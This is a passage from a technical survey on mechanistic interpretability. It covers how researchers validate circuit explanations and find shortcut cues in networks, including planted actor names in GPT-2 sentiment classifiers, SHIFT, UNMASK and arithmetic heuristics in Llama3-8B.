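If a network uses different mechanisms for different inputs, an explanation can use one algorithm for the inputs a shortcut covers and another for the rest, and it can leave some inputs unexplained. Pislar, Magliacane and Geiger proposed explanations of this kind, called combined causal models, in 2025. There is a trade-off between how many inputs such a model explains and how accurately it explains them.

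Take the 10,000 strings again. The shortcut explains 9,000 of them perfectly. Suppose a second algorithm matches the network on 570 of the 600 shorter strings that remain, but on only 230 of the 400 longer ones. The researcher then has three options:

| Inputs the explanation covers | Number | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Only those the shortcut settles | 9,000 | 100% |
| Those and the shorter remaining strings | 9,600 | 99.7% |
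| All | 10,000 | 98% |

Overall agreement hardly falls, but the explanation is right on only 57.5% of the last 400 strings. It would be more honest to leave those 400 unexplained. An explanation that covers only the first 9,000 strings, however, describes just the shortcut.

The researcher has to fix the rule for choosing an algorithm before looking at the results, and the rule must depend on the input. Suppose three algorithms each guess independently between two answers. At least one of them will match the network 87.5% of the time, so a researcher who picked the best algorithm for each string afterwards would seem to have explained most of the network's answers.

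Matching answers is also a weak test. A stronger test checks whether activation patching changes the network's output as the chosen algorithm predicts.

Even that test can't always show whether the network takes separate routes. Suppose one explanation says the network rejects any string that starts with a closing bracket and otherwise checks the counts and the order, while another says it rejects the string if any of these three checks fails. Both explanations predict the same answer whatever values a researcher gives the three signals. They differ in whether the other checks still have any influence once the start check has failed. If removing the ordering signal from a run on `)(()` lowers the logit for "unbalanced", the network is still using that signal and hasn't switched to a separate route. If the logit doesn't change, the network may have switched, or the other signals may already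 be enough to push the logit to its limit.

### Validating each step

*Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more systematic check. It treats the network and the explanation as two programs with matching steps, and requires them to agree at every step as well as in the final answer.

This takes two translations. An abstraction function, $\alpha$, turns activations into the explanation's terms, for example into "the count check failed". A concretisation function, $\gamma$, turns such a statement back into activations. Let $t_{\le i}$ be the network's first $i$ steps and $h_{\le i}$ the explanation's. The first of their four main conditions, or axioms, is

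$$\Pr\big[\alpha_i(t_{\le i}(x)) = h_{\le i}(\alpha_0(x))\big] \ge 1-\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the error rate the researcher will accept. The four conditions combine two ways of running the explanation with two things to compare:

| | Compare the internal result | Compare the network's final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Run all the explanation's steps so far | Does it match what $\alpha$ reads from the network? | Does the answer stay the same if these steps replace the network's? |
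| Run one step, starting from the network's own state | Does the step give the result that $\alpha$ reads next? | Does the answer stay the same if this step replaces the network's? |

Testing each step separately isn't enough, because small errors can add up. If each of ten steps is wrong 2% of the time, independently of the others, about 18% of runs contain at least one error.

Comparing only final answers isn't enough either, because a redundant check can hide an error. If an explanation gets the ordering check wrong only for strings with unequal counts, the final answer stays the same, but comparing the internal results would reveal the error. Palumbo and colleagues say that causal scrubbing and causal abstraction tend to omit this comparison. They consider their own conditions necessary, though perhaps not always sufficient.

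A researcher can estimate $\varepsilon$ by counting failures on test inputs. For example, with 10 failures in 1,000, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%. Palumbo and colleagues applied the method to an existing explanation of a network that does modular addition and to a new explanation of a small transformer that decides whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. They concluded that the second network's early layers identify the individual conditions and its later layers check the possible assignments of true and false.

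The error rate is still an average, so the explanation that was right only half the time on 1,000 of the 10,000 strings would satisfy a limit of $\varepsilon = 5\%$ on the final answer. When inputs may take different routes, each condition should hold within each input group.

### Simplifications that work only on familiar data

An explanation can pass on every group of inputs in the test set and still fail on a new group. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues studied this in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2024), using two-layer transformers that predict the next symbol in balanced strings with 20 types of bracket. The first layer seems to calculate how deeply nested each position is, and the second uses this depth to find the most recent unclosed bracket.

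Researchers often try to make the second layer easier to understand by keeping only the few directions in which its activations vary most. Friedman and colleagues put such simplified activations back into the network. With as few as four directions, the simplified network made almost the same predictions as the original on strings whose sequence of opening and closing brackets had occurred in training. On new sequences, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified network often made different predictions. Someone relying on the simplification would have expected the original to generalise much worse than it did.

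Another simplification had the opposite problem. The second layer puts almost all its attention on one bracket, so the researchers made it put all of it there. The simplified network worked well on new sequences, but on strings with deeper nesting than in training, it did slightly better than the original, which was right about 75% of the time.

Keeping only the directions with the most variance is risky for networks with shortcuts. If a signal takes one of two values and is on for a share $p$ of inputs, its variance is proportional to $p(1-p)$. A signal that is on for 1% of inputs therefore has about one twenty-fifth of the variance of an equally strong signal that is on for half of them. The full computation may depend on such a rare signal, which the simplification would discard first.

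### Parts that mislead when examined alone

*Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* criticizes methods that examine a single attention pattern or weight matrix. Its work on balanced strings proves a condition for optimal attention that very different attention patterns can satisfy, so a head's pattern alone is weak evidence about the algorithm. Self-repair makes it even harder to judge a component by itself.

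Replacing components with ones that are easier to interpret can also change the apparent algorithm. A cross-layer transcoder replaces a network's MLPs with many features. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of several later layers. The transcoder is trained to reproduce the MLPs' outputs with only a few features active at a time.

Suppose one MLP in a bracket network detects unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and a later MLP uses this signal to produce evidence for "unbalanced". A single transcoder feature could detect the unequal counts at the first layer and write both MLPs' outputs directly. It would reproduce the activations on ordinary strings with one active feature instead of two, but the explanation would omit the later MLP's dependence on the first. One can check for this by changing the first MLP's output. The later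 MLP would respond in the original network, so if the transcoder's version of its output stays the same, the explanation has left out that dependence.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) argue more generally in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* that circuits built from such substitutes may partly reflect the chosen abstraction instead of the model's own mechanism. They also note that these methods don't fully explain where attention heads attend.

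### Predicting which inputs the model will get wrong

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried to avoid substitutes by training simpler models to continue Python code. They forced most of the weights to be zero so that each neuron had few connections. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. For each of 20 small tasks, the researchers searched for the smallest set of parts that could still do the task. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall loss.

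One task was to close a list of numbers. A flat list needs `]` and a nested one needs `]]`, so the model must know how many brackets are open. The circuit works in three steps:

1. The encoding of each `[` marks it as an opening bracket.
2. An attention head in layer 2 averages these marks over all the text so far, and writes the result to one number in the residual stream.
3. An attention head in layer 4 compares this number with a threshold. Above it, the head adds evidence for `]]`.

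The second step is a shortcut. The model needs the number of brackets still open, but the head computes the share of tokens that are opening brackets, much as Redwood's head 0.0 does. This suggests two ways to make the model fail. Suppose the model outputs `]]` when the share is above 0.07 and `]` when it is below. A flat list with one opening bracket in 20 tokens gives 0.05, and a nested one with two gives 0.10, so the model is right about both. But an unmatched opening bracket in a comment before the flat list raises the share to roughly 0.10, and the model should wrongly output `]]`. If the nested list grows to 100 tokens with no more opening brackets, the share falls to 0.02, and the model should wrongly output `]`.

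Gao and colleagues tried both and found the errors they had predicted. The second kind of error also occurred in the complete model and varied with the size of the number that the layer 2 head writes.

This is a stronger test than a high faithfulness score, because the prediction was about inputs unlike those used to find the circuit and could easily have been wrong. The second result alone would be less convincing, since long inputs cause errors for many reasons. But a general weakness on long inputs would not explain why an extra bracket in a comment pushes the answer in the opposite direction.

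Ordinary models of similar ability also failed on long nested lists. They may use the same kind of average, but Gao and colleagues don't trace a circuit in them, so a general problem with length could also explain the failures. Varying only the number of earlier opening brackets, with length fixed, could distinguish the two explanations.

The circuit is also less complete than the three steps suggest. Its main parts have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the researchers left out some other components that seemed redundant. They tested their circuits by replacing everything else with average values (mean ablation), and they acknowledge that the circuits don't fully meet the stricter standard of causal scrubbing. Mean ablation did have one advantage over patching between paired prompts. In a task that depended on a variable's name, both prompts in each pair used the same name,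 so patching missed the part of the circuit that copied it.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of similar ability, so sparse training can't simply replace ordinary training. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights in such models can be explained individually, which is not true of ordinary models. But it points out that one weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each, so a weight may play a different role on inputs the model handles with a shortcut than on other inputs.

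## Finding shortcuts in language models that classify text

Ordinary text, unlike bracket strings, has no exact rule that separates reliable checks from unreliable ones. Researchers who study text classifiers therefore often plant a shortcut during training, so that they know which cue the network could have learned and can test whether their methods find it.

### Planting an actor's name

In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) studied shortcuts in GPT-2 using film reviews from IMDB. They cut each review to two sentences, usually around an actor's name, and trained the model to label it positive or negative. The training set had 24,862 reviews, half of them positive. In a few of these, the researchers replaced the actor's name with one of two arbitrarily chosen names. In one version, Tom Hanks appeared only in positive reviews and Nicolas Cage only in negative ones.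 In the table, these are the positive and the negative name.

The default setting put the planted names in 72 reviews, or about 0.3% of the training set. (The paper also gives this setting as 0.03%, but that would be only seven reviews.) The test used about 10,000 reviews, each in three versions that differed only in the name. These are the average accuracies of four models, each trained with a different pair of names:

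| Test reviews | With the positive name | With the original name | With the negative name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 96.8% | 84.1% | 54.3% |
| Negative | 33.4% | 69.9% | 87.4% |

When the name pointed to the wrong label, accuracy fell by an average of

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(84.1-54.3)+(69.9-33.4)\big] \approx 33 \text{ percentage points}.$$

The shortcut covered only 0.3% of the training data, yet the models relied on it heavily. A test set drawn from the same source would not have revealed this, because the names would have predicted the right labels there too. *When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026) makes the same argument about fake news and sarcasm detectors, which can rely on text length. It recommends also testing a classifier on a second dataset and on texts of controlled length.

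When names appeared in 1% of the training reviews, the four models trained this way correctly classified only 1% to 7% of negative reviews containing the positive name. With names in 0.1%, or about 25 reviews, Eshuijs and colleagues report a significant effect, but their appendix shows that the positive name lowered accuracy on negative reviews by about 15 points in two models and by less than one point in the other two. Each model had its own pair of names, so the difference could come from the names or from chance in training.

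The researchers also varied the names' purity, which is the share of a name's appearances that have the expected label. At a frequency of 0.1% and a purity of 80%, a misleading name still lowered accuracy by 4 points. Some of this reliance is reasonable, because a name with 80% purity predicts the label correctly 80% of the time, while the models averaged 77% accuracy on the original reviews.

### From the name to the label

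To find the components responsible, Eshuijs and colleagues used path patching, which changes a component's signal along one chosen path. They took 200 positive reviews containing the negative name and copied each one, replacing the name with a neutral one of the same gender and number of tokens. They then replaced activations in the original run with those from the copy and measured how much the difference between the two labels' logits changed.

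A few attention heads had most of the direct effect on the output, and no MLP had much. The most important was head 11.2, followed by heads 10.10 and 10.6. GPT-2 has twelve layers, numbered from zero, so these heads are in the last two. The researchers call them label heads. Head 11.2 attended more to the planted name than to neutral names, and its output also gave stronger evidence for a label.

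A second round of patching changed only what the label heads copy from other positions. The first MLP had the largest effect, and many later MLPs also contributed. The researchers think the first MLP adds information about the actor at the name's position, and the label heads then copy this to the last token and turn it into evidence for a label.

The evidence for the MLP's role is weaker. It rests partly on earlier research that found early MLPs retrieve facts about named people. But very little computation comes before the first MLP, so replacing its output largely replaces the network's information about which name is in the text. The patching results could be the same if the MLP only passed on the name's identity and the label heads had learned how to use it.

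To test whether this circuit was sufficient to produce the effect, the researchers copied its activations from runs with the negative name into runs with a neutral one. On positive reviews, accuracy was 83.1% with the neutral name and 63.5% with the negative name. Copying only the circuit's activations lowered accuracy to 72.1%, which is 57% of the full drop. On negative reviews, where the negative name helps, copying them reproduced 69% of the gain. A substantial part of the effect therefore depends on other parts of the model.

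The appendix repeats the search with other names and frequencies. The three most important heads differed between models but were always in the last three layers. When the planted names were rarer, the effect was spread over more components. A researcher would have to search for the heads again to remove the shortcut from another trained copy.

### Whether the decision comes before the rest of the review

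Eshuijs and colleagues conclude that the label heads push the model towards a label "before processing the complete input". Their results don't support this if "before" refers to the order of the network's computations. The label heads act at the last token, which can attend to the whole review, and by then at least ten layers have processed every word. Only one MLP comes after head 11.2, so this shortcut takes effect near the end of the network.

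The experiments show that the answer can depend heavily on a few tokens, which is the other sense of "early". But the rest of the review still matters. The models classified 54.3% of positive reviews correctly even with the negative name.

A weaker version of the claim could be true. In GPT-2, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so the activations at the actor's name don't depend on any later words. If those activations already favour one label, they contain evidence for it before the rest of the review, but not yet a decision. To test for an early decision, one could fit readouts at the last token in every layer and compare reviews containing a planted name with copies containing a neutral one. If the decision is made early, the readouts should settle on a label several layers sooner for the reviews with the planted name.

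### Tracing a label back to words

The researchers turned their findings into a method for scoring the words of a review, which they call Head-based Token Attribution (HTA). It measures how much label evidence the attention heads bring from each token to the last one. For any activation $z$, let

$$\mathrm{LD}(z) = z \cdot (W_U[A] - W_U[B])$$

be its direct contribution to the logit for "negative" (A) minus the logit for "positive" (B). The method has four steps:

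1. Compute LD for each attention head's output at the last token $T$, and keep the heads where its size exceeds a threshold. Call this set $\mathcal{H}$.
2. For each of these heads and each token $i$, compute what the head would write if it attended only to that token. This is $x_i W_{VO}$, where $x_i$ is the residual stream that the head reads at token $i$, and $W_{VO}$ combines the head's weights for reading and writing. Take the LD of the result.
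3. Multiply this by $A_{T,i}$, the attention that the head actually pays to the token.
4. Add up the results over all the heads:

$$\mathrm{HTA}(i) = \sum_{(l,h)\in\mathcal{H}} A^{l,h}_{T,i}\,\mathrm{LD}\big(x^{l-1}_i W^{l,h}_{VO}\big).$$

Suppose a head gives 60% of its attention to an actor's surname, and the surname would contribute 2.0 towards "negative" if it received all the attention. The surname's score is 0.6 × 2.0 = 1.2. If the word "enjoyed" gets 10% of the attention and would contribute −3.0 with all of it, its score is 0.1 × (−3.0) = −0.3. If we ignore constant terms and layer normalisation, a head's scores add up to its total direct contribution to the label.

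Eshuijs and colleagues tested whether HTA gives planted names scores of larger magnitude than neutral ones, and compared it with two established methods, LIME and integrated gradients. LIME hides random words and fits a simple model to the changes in the output. Integrated gradients adds up the output's gradients as the input changes from a blank baseline to the real text. HTA and LIME were about equally good at ranking planted names above neutral ones, and both beat integrated gradients. HTA also left a wider gap between the two groups relative to their spread, which makes it easier to choose a threshold without knowing which names were planted. It needs only one run of the network per review, while LIME needs at least 1,000.

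This test compares names only with other names, which is easier than finding an unknown cue. On reviews without planted names, HTA often gave high scores to ordinary sentiment words, as LIME did. HTA also picked out the "10" in a rating of "4/10" and part of the director Tarantino's name. Ratings are a known shortcut in these reviews, and directors' names could be another.

A high score doesn't prove that the word itself is responsible. By the later layers, a token's residual stream also contains information from earlier words, so a full stop may score highly because the network has gathered the meaning of the sentence there. Editing the suspected word can help show whether it is responsible. HTA can also miss a head that affects the label mainly through a later MLP, because it selects heads by their direct contributions.

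### Removing the label heads

The researchers then ablated the heads that HTA had identified. The table shows accuracy afterwards, with the change in percentage points in brackets:

| Test reviews | With the positive name | With the original name | With the negative name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 89.4% (−8.3) | 82.2% (−0.3) | 81.4% (+18.5) |
| Negative | 61.8% (+30.2) | 73.1% (+0.6) | 74.8% (−13.9) |

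After ablation, a misleading name lowered accuracy by an average of 6 points instead of 30, and accuracy on the original reviews hardly changed. The negative name lowered accuracy on positive reviews by only 0.8 points, but the positive name still lowered accuracy on negative reviews by 11.3. The accuracies before ablation match those of one model in the appendix, trained with Tom Hanks and Nicolas Cage, so the experiment doesn't show how well ablation works for the other names.

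The ablation also helps explain why the circuit was incomplete. Removing the label heads eliminated nearly all of the negative name's effect on positive reviews, but the path from the first MLP through those heads restored only 57% of it. Much of the missing effect probably reaches the same heads from other components, such as the later MLPs.

If the cue is known, one can also reduce its influence without changing the network. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) use a second model to rewrite the input with different values of the cue, then take a weighted average of the classifier's predictions. They report that their best version comes close to models fine-tuned on data in which the cue is balanced.

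### Letting people judge the network's features

Patching neutral names into a run requires a researcher to suspect names in the first place. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) propose a method called SHIFT for cues that nobody has listed. It uses sparse autoencoders, separately trained networks that rewrite an activation $x$ as

$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\,v_i + b + \varepsilon(x),$$

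where $b$ is a constant, $\varepsilon(x)$ is the remaining error, and only a few of the coefficients $f_i(x)$ are nonzero for any input. The learned directions $v_i$ are called features, and people can often recognise what a feature responds to. SHIFT works as follows:

1. Estimate how much each feature affects the classifier's loss, and keep the most important ones.
2. Have a person look at the texts that activate each feature most, and at the words it makes more likely, and decide whether it is relevant to the task.
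3. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
4. If accuracy suffers, retrain the final linear layer on the original data, with those features still removed.

The researchers tested SHIFT on biographies of professors and nurses. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted every label as well as profession did. The test data had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. In the table, "gender" is the classifier's accuracy when its answers are scored against the person's gender instead of their profession. It should be close to 50%. The worst group is the combination of gender and profession with the lowest accuracy.

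| Model | Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Pythia-70M | SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Pythia-70M | SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Pythia-70M | Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Original | 67.7% | 81.9% | 18.2% |
| Gemma-2-2B | SHIFT | 76.0% | 51.5% | 50.0% |
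| Gemma-2-2B | SHIFT with retraining | 95.0% | 52.4% | 92.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Trained on balanced data | 95.0% | 50.6% | 93.1% |

With retraining, SHIFT nearly matched a classifier trained on balanced data, although it used no labelled examples in which gender and profession disagreed. Removing the same number of random features had almost no effect, so the choice of features mattered. The researchers also tried removing individual neurons, but could interpret essentially none of them. Even when they used the balanced data to choose the neurons most responsible for the gender signal, accuracy on the worst group was only 41.5% for Pythia and 5.6% for Gemma. These neurons also carried information about profession.

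The researchers who judged the features removed 55 of 67 in Pythia and 43 of 46 in Gemma. They had built the gender cue into the data themselves, so the experiment is weaker evidence that people would recognise a cue they did not expect. A person can also mislabel a feature, and anything in the autoencoder's error term remains uninterpreted.

*SAEBench* (2025) turned this kind of test into an automatic score for autoencoders:

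$$S = \frac{A_{\text{abl}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{base}}},$$

where the three accuracies are those of the classifier after ablation, before ablation, and when trained without the misleading correlation. Applied to the profession accuracies above, the formula gives 0.86 for Pythia and 0.30 for Gemma without retraining. After retraining, both reach about 1. The low score for Gemma reflects damage to the useful signal, because its match with gender had already fallen almost to 50%.

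The available features also depend on how the autoencoder was trained. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) trained autoencoders from different random starting points on image networks and matched their features by direction. Removing a feature and removing its match had nearly the same effect for 12% to 70% of pairs, depending on the setting. If the same is true of text, two people using SHIFT with different autoencoders could agree about what a feature means and still change the classifier differently.

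### Searching for cues automatically

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates more of the search. A language model reads unlabelled training examples and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short program that returns true or false. The method keeps patterns that are associated with the same label in two separate parts of the data. It then checks whether the classifier predicts that label too often for texts that contain the pattern but have a different correct label. Finally, a language model edits the pattern out of the text while trying to preserve the correct label. If the classifier then gives the associated label a lower probability, the method counts the pattern as one the classifier uses.

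On MNLI, the method selected ten patterns, including several forms of word overlap and the use of negation. BERT relied on nine of them and a related model, RoBERTa, on six. The combination of "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis was strongly associated with one label, but neither model relied on it. Finding word overlap is less impressive, because the language model that proposed the patterns may have been trained on text about this well-known weakness.

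UNMASK found many words associated with sentiment in two sets of film reviews, but none of the 13 patterns it could test had a significant effect on BERT. This is expected, because such words express the sentiment that the classifier should detect. Replacing one word of praise with another should not change the classifier's answer.

UNMASK might also have missed the planted actors. It works from a sample of 5,000 training examples, which would include only about 14 of the 72 reviews with planted names. These would be split between two names and two parts of the data, leaving very few for each statistical test. UNMASK also can't find patterns that are impossible to write as a simple program, such as a writing style. An edit may change several things at once, so a fall in probability can overstate the effect of any single pattern.

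### Arithmetic by many partial rules

People who look for a shortcut usually assume that there is also a full computation. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) describe a case where there may be none. They studied how four language models complete arithmetic prompts such as "226 − 68 =", focusing on Llama3-8B, which represents each number up to 1,000 as a single token. In that model, a few attention heads bring the two numbers and the operation to the last position, where MLPs in the upper half of the network produce the answer. When the researchers replaced everything outside this circuit with average values, the circuit had a faithfulness of 0.96.

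The researchers then examined the 200 most important neurons in each of 16 layers, separately for each of the four operations. Many responded to a simple pattern. For example, one neuron was active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and raised the logits of numbers in that range. They could assign 91% of the neurons to at least one such rule, or heuristic.

Several weak rules can together determine an exact answer. Suppose one rule favours results from 150 to 180, another favours results ending in 8, and a third favours results that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Only 158 satisfies all three. No single rule gives the answer here, unlike in the bracket task, where one failed check is enough to reject a string.

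Ablation supported this account. When Nikankin and colleagues removed all the neurons for one heuristic, accuracy on the sums it applied to fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95%, a larger drop than on other sums. Removing neurons from several heuristics relevant to the same sum reduced accuracy much more than removing the same number from irrelevant ones. The sums the model got wrong had more relevant heuristics on average than those it got right, so its mistakes did not come from having too few. The combined push of those heuristics towards the right answer was slightly weaker on the sums it got wrong.

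They also looked at versions of another model, Pythia-6.9B, saved during training. The rules accumulated gradually, and removing them damaged arithmetic even in the earliest version that could do it well. The researchers found no sign that the rules had replaced a different method.

It is less clear that these rules are an alternative to an algorithm. A neuron that detects results between 150 and 180 must receive some information about the difference between the two numbers, so part of the subtraction has already happened. Estimating a result's size and then finding its last digit could also count as an algorithm, even if the computation is spread across many neurons. The 91% figure doesn't show that the rules fully explain those neurons, because the list of heuristics came from patterns that people recognised, and a neuron counted as a match if its overlap with a rule exceeded 0.6. Models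 that represent each digit separately may work differently.

### From planted names to larger models

Recent studies find similar mechanisms in somewhat larger models. In *Confidence Without Cause*, Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026) wrote physics problems containing a detail that can't affect the answer, such as the floor area of the laboratory in a question about kinetic energy. They wrote four versions of each problem that differed only in this detail, and used a computer algebra system to confirm that all four had the same answer.

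The researchers counted a model as sensitive on a problem if the log-probability of the right answer fell by at least 0.5 between the first version and any other, so that the probability fell by a factor of at least 1.65. By this measure, Qwen2.5-7B was sensitive on 50% of 140 problems and Llama-3.1-8B on 23%. Qwen answered all four versions of the kinetic energy problem correctly, but its confidence changed, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the effect. Of the 32 problems that affected Llama, 25 also affected Qwen, compared with 16 expected by chance, so some problems seem to mislead both models.

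Mishra and colleagues then removed four attention heads in layer 16 of Qwen's 28, using 20 problems on which the model was especially sensitive. They report that this cancelled the sensitivity, while random changes of the same size had almost no effect. But the average change was 187% of the original fall in confidence, so the model became more confident in the altered versions than in the first one. The heads influence the effect, but removing them did not make the model's confidence independent of the irrelevant detail. The researchers claim this localised mechanism only for Qwen.

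*How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) also reports that a few heads matter when persuasive text changes a model's choice from a list of options. Like the label heads in GPT-2, they act at the last token of the prompt. However, the main one in Llama-3 8B is in layer 17 of 32, not near the top of the network.

These results make it more plausible that a few heads often carry a misleading cue to the position where a model answers. They don't show how often this happens in larger models, or whether removing the heads there would be as harmless as it was in GPT-2. Tests of cue removal still tend to use small models. For example, *Aligned Training* (2026) evaluates its autoencoders with a SHIFT-style test on Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B.

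Planted names are also an unusually easy case. They are short, appear at known positions and can be swapped without changing the rest of the review. A natural cue such as gender can appear in pronouns, names and many other words, and may share neurons with information that the task needs. People also often use a large language model as a classifier by giving it instructions. Any shortcut then comes from its earlier training, where nobody knows how often the cue appeared or how reliably it matched the label. The GPT-2 study shows that 72 examples can be enough to create a strong shortcut during fine-tuning, but we can't assume the same number applies to a model that learned the cue in another way.
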